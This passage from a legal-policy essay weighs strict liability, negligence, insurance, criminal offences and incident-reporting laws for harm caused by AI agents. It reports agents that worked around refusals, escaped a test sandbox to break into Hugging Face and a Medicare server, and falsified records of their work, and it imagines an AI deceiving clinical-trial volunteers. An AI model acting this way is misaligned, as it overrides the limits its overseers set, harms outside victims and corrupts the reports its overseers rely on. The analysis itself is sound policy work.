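Other courts use an older version of the test, which Maine's highest court adopted in a blasting case, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting, Inc* (2009). The study site Fiveable lists its six factors, which judges weigh together:

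- how high the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the place is
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A blasting company pays for damage from flying rock without proof of fault, but someone who trips over its cable has to prove the company was careless.

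The owner of a tiger is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. A dog's owner is strictly liable only for harm that results from dangerous tendencies that are abnormal for a dog and that the owner knows or has reason to know about. The rule for dogs is closer to the case of the developer in the vaccine example, whose published report shows that it knew its agents work around refusals. But if every company's agents do this, the tendency is not abnormal for an agent, and the rule would not make the developer strictly liable.

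### The case for treating frontier AI like dynamite

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, criticises negligence law in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) for examining how people carry out an activity but seldom whether they should have done it at all. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

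Weil thinks a developer that runs the usual tests before a release is unlikely to be liable when somebody defeats its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. The usual tests may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI system reliably do what its makers want. A developer that has to pay for all the harm, however careful it was, has a reason to delay a release until better safeguards exist.

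Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School disputes this account of negligence law in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan expects juries to judge a developer the same way if it releases a model despite a serious risk of dangerous behaviour. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and the developers all say they took reasonable precautions. If Ramakrishnan is right, strict liability would matter most where the release was reasonable given what the developer knew, but harm followed.

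Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, proposed strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect, so Porcaro argues that some risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro suggests that a victim might recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or its user. Under strict liability, jurors would not have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer would have done.

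The OpenAI case, which Porcaro calls "a perfect example", is an awkward one. OpenAI ran the test with its safeguards switched off, and its commercial set-up would probably have made such attacks much rarer. The legal test concerns the risk that remains after reasonable care, so an accident in which ordinary care was missing is poor evidence of that risk. The restart of 7 July supports Porcaro better, because OpenAI had spent two days closing the routes it knew about and the agents still found another.

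### Why courts may refuse

Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that a criminal case over Hugging Face would succeed, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A judge who applies the older test could reach that result through the sixth factor. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

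The newer test leaves out the activity's value but excludes activities in common use. Weil and Porcaro can answer that millions of people use AI models but only a few companies build the most powerful ones. Ramakrishnan expects that answer to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build such models. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. That reasoning would protect the developer that supplied the wholesaler's model, but not OpenAI, which was running its own agents.

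Shavell (2018), an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks the common-use condition is a mistake. The condition exempts common activities from strict liability no matter how dangerous they are. Shavell surveyed other countries and found none that limits strict liability this way. An American judge who follows the newer Restatement must still apply the condition.

Porcaro concedes that strict liability also does not easily cover stolen data and lost money, because the doctrine developed around injuries and property damage. It might therefore help the clinic, whose vaccines spoiled, but Hugging Face would have much the same trouble as in negligence. Even the clinic would have to show that its loss was the kind of harm that makes frontier AI dangerous. Its claim fits well if a judge decides that the danger is agents tampering with systems after a refusal, but if the judge decides that the danger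 is AI-designed weapons, a lorry at the wrong depot falls outside it.

English law has a similar doctrine from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. He had to pay although he had not been careless himself. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) raises the comparison with agents that escape. But English judges have limited the rule to damage to a neighbour's land, so it would help neither Hugging Face nor the clinic. Australia's High Court abolished it as a separate rule in 1994, leaving claimants to rely on negligence.

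Legislators could remove these obstacles. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would make developers strictly liable when their most powerful models cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's losses. In the earlier $1,000,000 example, a contract of that kind moved the developer's whole share to the wholesaler.

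None of the known intrusions came near those thresholds, so their victims would still have to prove fault or a defect. The CLAIM Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October, is aimed more at ordinary victims. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### What each rule does to a company's decision

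Economists value strict liability mainly because it makes companies take account of the harm they risk to others. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to run a team of agents for a year. The agents have a 1 per cent chance of causing outsiders a $50 million loss, so the expected loss is $500,000. A $300,000 precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected loss to $100,000. Because the precaution costs less than the $400,000 it saves, a firm that omits it is negligent. After paying for it, the firm would make a profit of $80,000 before any compensation.

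Under negligence, the firm pays for the precaution and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it runs the agents and outsiders bear the remaining $100,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, the firm bears that loss and expects to end up $20,000 worse off, so it does not run the agents. If nobody else benefits from the agents, not running them is the better result, because they would do $100,000 of expected harm to earn the firm $80,000.

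If the firm had only $10 million in assets, its victims could collect no more than that. Under strict liability, its expected payment would fall to 0.2 per cent of $10 million, or $20,000, so it would again go ahead. It would do even better without the precaution, making $380,000 before compensation and expecting to pay 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000.

| Rule | Firm's assets | Expected profit with the precaution | Expected profit without it | What the firm does |
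|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | More than $50 million | $80,000 | Loss of $120,000 | Buys the precaution and goes ahead |
| Strict liability | More than $50 million | Loss of $20,000 | Loss of $120,000 | Does not run the agents |
| Negligence | $10 million | $80,000 | $280,000 | Goes ahead without the precaution |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $60,000 | $280,000 | Goes ahead without the precaution |
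| Strict liability with $50 million of compulsory, accurately priced insurance | $10 million | Loss of $20,000 | Loss of $120,000 | Does not run the agents |

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability to a company that could not pay for the harm it risks. For example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, one with a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, an accident would bankrupt the developer either way, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer had been careful if it chose the safer release, and it would survive.

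The same effect appears in the table, but it is small. For the firm with $10 million, the precaution reduces expected payments by $100,000 under negligence and by $80,000 under strict liability. The firm would therefore buy a $90,000 precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. It would not buy the $300,000 one under either rule.

### Insurance, and insurers who are leaving

Compulsory insurance deals with the problem more directly, because the insurer has the money that the firm lacks. If the premium equaled the expected cost of claims, $50 million of cover would cost the firm $100,000 a year with the precaution and $500,000 without it. The firm would then have the same financial incentive to take the precaution as a firm rich enough to pay the damages itself.

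Weil supports requiring developers to carry insurance in a summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The required coverage would increase with the system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that underestimated the risk would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it before going ahead.

Insurance rewards care only if the insurer can tell whether a precaution is in place. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge careful and careless firms the same. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, the main obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

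Many insurers are responding by seeking to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that American state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. In January the analytics company Verisk released standard exclusions for certain losses from generative AI, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, and most insurers use its wording.

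A few insurers sell AI cover, but their maximum limits are between $25 million and $50 million per customer. The firm in the example could just about buy what it needs. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a third of the smallest property loss that the Future of Life Institute's bill counts as a catastrophe. If a law required cover that no insurer would sell, it would in effect ban the activity. Some supporters of strict liability may want that for the riskiest systems, but legislators should make that decision openly.

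In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) suggests that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer. It would enforce standards and review its members' incidents, with the members' own money at stake. The members would understand one another's safeguards better than an outside insurer could, though companies that expect to be reviewed in turn may be lenient with each other.

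### Paying for near misses

Some possible losses are too large for any insurer to cover. To account for those, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the system has shown that it will deceive people in a way nobody intended, and a more capable system might hide this tendency until it could do far more harm. Weil would make the company pay for creating that risk as well as for the injuries.

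In the worked example, the firm with $10 million would leave $40 million of a large accident unpaid. Suppose its agents cause 100 small accidents for every large one. An extra $400,000 in damages for each small accident would cover that $40 million, and the firm would again expect to pay for all the harm it risks. If there were only two small accidents for every large one, the extra damages would have to be $20 million per accident, which the firm does not have. Weil argues that punitive damages can cover harm 1,000 times larger than a company can insure against if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but that they will probably not deter the worst risks if there are only ten.

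In practice, the scheme would need new legislation, because American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not happen. It also needs a victim who sues, because a court can add punitive damages only in a lawsuit. As Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, OpenAI itself called the July attack a "warning shot", but Hugging Face chose to repair the damage in partnership with OpenAI.

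### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for an industry whose worst accident could bankrupt the company that causes it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends similar rules for AI catastrophes, under which the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim from only one party. In many countries, the operator of a nuclear plant pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

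Countries combine liability caps and compulsory cover differently. In the United States, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes a pool of roughly $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability to that total. The United Kingdom has a lower cap, rising to €1.2 billion, and requires operators to have cover for that amount. Japan has no cap, but it required only 120 billion yen of cover for a large plant. Compensation for the Fukushima accident of 2011 ran to trillions of yen, and the government had to finance the operator so that it could keep paying.

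Fukushima shows that unlimited liability does little for victims if the company cannot pay. But capping liability affects a company's decisions in the same way as a lack of assets. In the worked example, a $10 million cap would cut even a rich firm's expected payment to $20,000. Weil therefore rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI, arguing that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. The 2024 paper responds that above some very high figure, more liability reduces activity instead of increasing care, and that insurers need a limit before they will provide cover.

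Exclusive liability would make it easier for victims of an agent chain to sue, since the clinic would have only one company to pursue. But if that company were always the developer, the wholesaler would owe nothing even when the broad permissions it gave its agents contributed to the harm. A nuclear site is controlled by one operator, whereas control over an agent is usually divided between the company that trains it and the company that decides what it can access.

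### Does liability change behaviour?

The best measurements of how liability affects safety come from older industries. Workers' compensation is close to strict liability with compulsory insurance, because employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless, and larger employers pay higher premiums if they have more accidents. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation.

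Insurance requirements can also reach firms that would otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental liabilities. Small producers polluted less and produced less, and larger companies took over most of the lost production. This gives some support to critics of AI liability such as Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who worries about its effect on smaller developers. Weil (2025) tries to answer that worry in *The Case for AI Liability*. The Texas result also suggests that some of the small producers had been profitable only because other people bore their risks.

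Without an insurance requirement, companies can move dangerous work into a firm with fewer assets to pay damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could do the same by putting its riskiest agents in a separate firm.

Two other studies show that liability can fail to make people safer. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that when American states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent, and the patients did no worse. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order tests and treatment of little value. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that after a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old, the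 chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent because owners and pilots took more care.

The aircraft result is a reason against making AI developers pay for all harm. Pilots decide when to fly and whether to file a flight plan, much as the wholesaler decides what its agents may change. A deployer that knows the developer will pay has less reason to be careful. The result does not apply to cases such as Hugging Face, where OpenAI was both developer and deployer and nobody else could have taken the missing precautions.

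### Useful work that strict liability would stop

In the worked example, strict liability gave the better result only because nobody except the firm gained from the agents. Suppose other people also get $50,000 of benefit that they don't pay for. Running the agents then produces $130,000 of benefit and $100,000 of expected harm, but the firm still expects to lose $20,000 under strict liability, so it stops running them. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for AI models, because a general-purpose technology has many benefits that its makers cannot charge for.

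Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise useful activities. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to make the model refuse those questions.

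This argument works well for information but much less well for agents that break into things. We lose little if a developer makes its agents too reluctant to alter strangers' bookings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls liability a "particularly perilous tool" for AI, compares AI to electricity. Nobody sues the power company when a customer misuses electricity, but the company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire. An agent that breaks in when nobody told it to is more like the fire than the misuse.

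Ramakrishnan accepts part of this point and proposes a rule between negligence and strict liability. If a model's behaviour resembles a crime or deliberate wrong by a person, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts would also compensate purely financial loss caused by such behaviour. Hugging Face could use this rule, and no judge would have to decide whether AI is like dynamite. But the developer in the vaccine example might still persuade a jury that it had taken every reasonable precaution, and the clinic would then have to seek compensation from the wholesaler.

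### What companies would stop looking for

Ramakrishnan also objects that liability of any kind discourages AI developers, through the threat of lawsuits, from discovering and reporting the dangers of their own models, which society depends on them to do. Under negligence, a developer's own tests can be used as evidence that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway. Strict liability removes that particular worry, because the developer owes the same compensation no matter what it knew.

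But developers have another reason to stay quiet, because victims often do not know who harmed them, or even that anyone did. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Under strict liability, telling them would have come close to agreeing to pay for the damage. The punitive damages Weil proposes would make admitting a near miss even more expensive. Weil concedes, in a reply to a reader of the 2024 summary, that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk those accidents reveal.

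Ramakrishnan concludes that relying on liability alone is "in certain respects perverse", and wants public bodies or independent experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anything goes wrong. The American government's approach has so far been much looser. On 9 October, Eastland reports, President Trump's new AI task force told companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but it did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

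## What duties could the law place on developers and deployers?

The task force's October instruction imposes a duty but no penalty. Several scholars and legislators want duties backed by penalties. Under such duties, a court would decide whether the company had done what it was required to do, such as keeping a test off the internet or reporting an intrusion on time. Nobody would need to show that a person intended an agent to break in, or that software can have intentions.

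### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former public-sector lawyer in Australia who now studies AI liability, would use a duty of this kind to fill the gap in criminal law. Under the offence Slabe proposed in August 2026, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

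The prosecutor would not have to match the agent's behaviour to an existing crime, which is the step where computer misuse law fails. Slabe also prefers this approach to Diamantis's suggestion of treating the agent as an employee, because an employer can be guilty however good its safeguards were.

The closest model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under it, a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The organisation can be guilty even if its directors knew nothing about the fraud. Parliament had already used the same structure for bribery and tax evasion. But section 199 still requires a human fraudster, so it would not reach the struggling hospital whose billing agent starts inventing codes by itself. Slabe's offence does not require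 a human wrongdoer, and it requires harm in place of the underlying crime.

American law has older models for holding company officers liable. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, who had played no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The chain's president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, noting that inspectors had already warned him about another warehouse. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

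Both cases separate the act from the fault, as Slabe's offence does, but they support it only in part because they concern individual officers and small penalties. They also place the burden of proof differently. If an officer argues that he was powerless to prevent the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it, whereas Slabe would make the company prove that it took care. Slabe also cites the American crime of failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, which was part of TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, but that crime still depends on a state of mind because the failure must be wilful. Slabe accepts that the proposed offence would fit more easily into British law.

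### Would OpenAI be guilty?

OpenAI developed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it would meet that part of the definition. Whether the harm was large enough depends on the threshold, which Slabe leaves open. The American laws on frontier models generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. None of the known intrusions would count if Congress borrowed those figures, but many probably would if it used the $5,000 loss threshold in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

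If the harm was enough, OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to its sandbox, the monitoring tool that raised an alert on 27 June, and the two days it spent on repairs in July. The purpose of the test explains the missing safeguards, but not the route to the internet, which agents had first used in May. OpenAI would also have to justify letting the run continue after the alert and restarting the tests on 7 July. On the published facts, the defence would probably fail, mainly because of the restart. Few of the existing laws covered so far would give a prosecutor as promising a case.

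The offence would be less useful in other cases. The Medicare break-in did little damage. Anthropic would have to show that it took enough care in relying on Irregular to seal the test environment, but Irregular could not be guilty because it did not develop the model. For the same reason, the wholesaler in the vaccine example, whose broad permissions caused much of the harm, could not be guilty, while the developer would have to defend itself in court. Changing "developed and deployed" to "developed or deployed" would fix this. The offence would then cover small firms with nobody to write procedures, unless legislators copied the British limit to large organisations.

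### Vague standards, a reversed burden and paperwork

A laboratory has to know in advance which precautions a jury will consider reasonable, and there is no agreed list for agents. Slabe's claim that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about is therefore premature. The British government publishes guidance on preventing fraud, and companies have had years to learn what courts expect on bribery. An AI offence would need similar guidance, kept up to date, to be fair.

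Reversing the burden of proof would make the company prove that it took reasonable precautions, so a court would convict if the evidence was evenly balanced. Slabe argues that this is justified because the company holds the evidence. The Hugging Face case supports the argument, since METR's three investigators could examine only what OpenAI let them see, and an ordinary prosecutor would know less. Another argument for the reversal is that a company cannot go to prison. The American constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime, but usually allows a legislature to make the defendant prove a defence. Congress would therefore have to write "reasonable precautions" into the law as a defence, as Slabe does.

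The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff, of failing to prevent bribery, although the company had reported the bribes itself. The jury rejected its defence that a small firm with honest values and several checks on payments did not need a detailed anti-bribery policy. Other companies could conclude that they should write a policy, whether or not they do more to prevent bribes. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, on-call responders and people in charge of incident response, and a reviewer who read only its procedures in June might have approved of them.

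A court can reduce this problem by asking what each precaution did on the day of the harm. Slabe imagines "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public". In such a trial, a policy that required staff to investigate alerts would count for little if they investigated an alert and then let the agents continue.

Skansen's conviction also gives companies a reason not to look for past intrusions. Several of the known intrusions were discovered because developers searched their own records, but Slabe's defence concerns only what a company did to prevent the harm. A developer that found an old intrusion and reported it promptly would get credit only if a prosecutor or judge chose to give it.

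Slabe does not expect many convictions but hopes the threat of conviction will change how companies behave. A court that convicts a company could put it on probation, order it to build a compliance programme under supervision, or have a model withdrawn. For a company as large as OpenAI, those orders might matter more than a fine.

### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion?

Some American states already have laws that require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets penalties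 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these laws to the Hugging Face intrusion and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

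Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's agents might count as deceptive because they evaded restrictions and stole information to pass a test, but the agents might also have been using every means they could find. The evaluation measured hacking skills and was not designed to provoke deception. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited.

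Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when little was public. The case for deception is stronger now, because METR later found that some agents had falsified records of their work, but the link to catastrophe remains weak. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the exclusion that Arnold and Llerena quote covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. The difference matters because most of the known intrusions happened during tests.

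Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require an incident to show a greater risk before it must be reported, because a regulator usually needs the report to find out whether it does. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face intrusion fits all of these descriptions. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies report minor events periodically, and sometimes in anonymous and aggregated form, so that a company is not worse off for having looked for problems.

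Even when an incident must be reported, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. California may share the reports with legislators and the federal government but exempts them from its public records law, according to the statute on the legal database Counsel Stack. The legislative summary of *SB 53* says large developers must also give California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This requirement could in principle have covered OpenAI's prototype, but only if OpenAI had assessed it for that risk.

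SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework but sets no standard for its quality. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a company could publish a statement that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many AI companies are quietly retreating from their safety commitments. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring reasonable safety protocols, but the governor signed it only after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

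### Europe, Singapore and Australia

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers, and also on deployers, but only on deployers who use a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses a person's credit. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

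An earlier start would have made little difference to the known cases. Tracking parcels is not a high-risk use, so the wholesaler would have had none of these duties. Andrew would have had none either, because under the Act someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. The Act also excludes most testing before a product reaches the market.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the Act's definition of "serious incident" was written for finished AI systems rather than the models behind them. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious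 harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face intrusion. The answer depends on whether stolen credentials and compromised machines amount to serious harm to property, and a similar question complicates negligence claims.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the most specific guidance on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit each agent's tools and data before deployment, give each agent an identity linked to a responsible person or department, decide which actions need human approval, and keep monitoring the agent once it is running. The framework is voluntary, so its main legal effect may come from claimants in negligence cases citing it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

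According to Information Age, the Australian government expects to introduce national AI standards in 2027, which may require AI companies to report when they mistakenly hack someone. Such a rule would apply to the Medicare break-in, and legislators would not have to decide whether the agent was deceptive or the risk catastrophic.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the week OpenAI announced the intrusion. It covers models of the same size as California's law does and puts more duties on richer companies. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

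All covered developers would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Developers would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident put somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt, but its definitions do not explain the term. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

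Large developers would also need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements. They would normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough, including for internal use. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. A licensed assessor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, but it could lose its licence if models it approved turned out not to be safe enough.

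When the 72-hour clock would have started in the Hugging Face case depends on the meaning of "loss of control". If the term covers agents reaching the internet against OpenAI's rules, the clock would have started around 26 May, when an internal team noticed this, six weeks before the attack. If it requires evidence that something had seized a server, the clock would have started on 5 July and run out on 8 July. OpenAI had restarted its tests by then, but the agents did not break into Hugging Face until 11 July.

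A report on 8 July could not have stopped the tests by itself. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's use of a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and an extra assessment would have taken longer than three days. Somebody senior at OpenAI would still have had to describe what had happened by the deadline, perhaps before the company decided to carry on. A report in May or June would have been far more useful, because officials would have had time to ask questions.

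In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so a report under the bill would have been due by 15 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 26 days after that deadline. If the break-in counted as a loss of control and OpenAI had not reported it until then, the penalty could have reached $26 million. But the report would have gone confidentially to an American official, and the bill's reporting rules don't require a developer to tell the victim. According to the Information Age timeline, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, read internal files, and created a small test file. An agency needs those details immediately to close the security gap, and notifying the victim would take a developer almost no effort once it knows. Information Age reports that OpenAI had notified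 "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity by late September.

The bill has critics who agree with its aims. It would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the ban on state laws doesn't depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the ban could remain and leave nothing in place of the state laws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that the bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That could matter in a case like Hugging Face, where an internal team saw agents' messages in May but incident response leaders say they never heard about them.

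Congress is some way from passing the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, three other members outlined a separate bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The details of the July version may therefore change.

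### A kill switch or a better door

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Klonick says in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models trained with at least $100 million of computing. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

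Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues that a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine too powerful to contain. In Klonick's view, the actual problem was that an ordinary company had switched off its safeguards, misconfigured its sandbox and exposed a stranger to harm. The record mostly supports this. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on 27 June but decided not to, and a kill switch does not help if staff see no reason to use it.

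Klonick also points out that most existing and proposed AI rules leave out what developers do in their own laboratories. She wants security standards for internal hacking tests, independent audits of containment, and liability for harm to third parties. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill this gap because it covers internal use, but its text on safety frameworks has no specific rule about containing agents during tests. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add one because of the Hugging Face incident.

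| Duty | Whom it binds | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence | Companies that develop and deploy an AI system | Harm above a threshold | Conviction; fine not specified | Proposal |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | Developers of frontier models | Harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force |
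| New York's RAISE Act, incident reports | Developers of frontier models | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Professional users of high-risk systems | Using the system | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Start put back from August 2026 to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, model developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
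| FRONTIER Act, incident reports | Developers of frontier models | Includes loss of control without injury | $1 million per day | Before the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI companies | A safety incident, for reports; the ability to shut systems down applies at all times | $20 million per day | Proposal |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | None | None | Voluntary |
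| Australia's standards | Not settled | May include mistaken intrusions | Not settled | Expected in 2027 |

### Making a chain traceable

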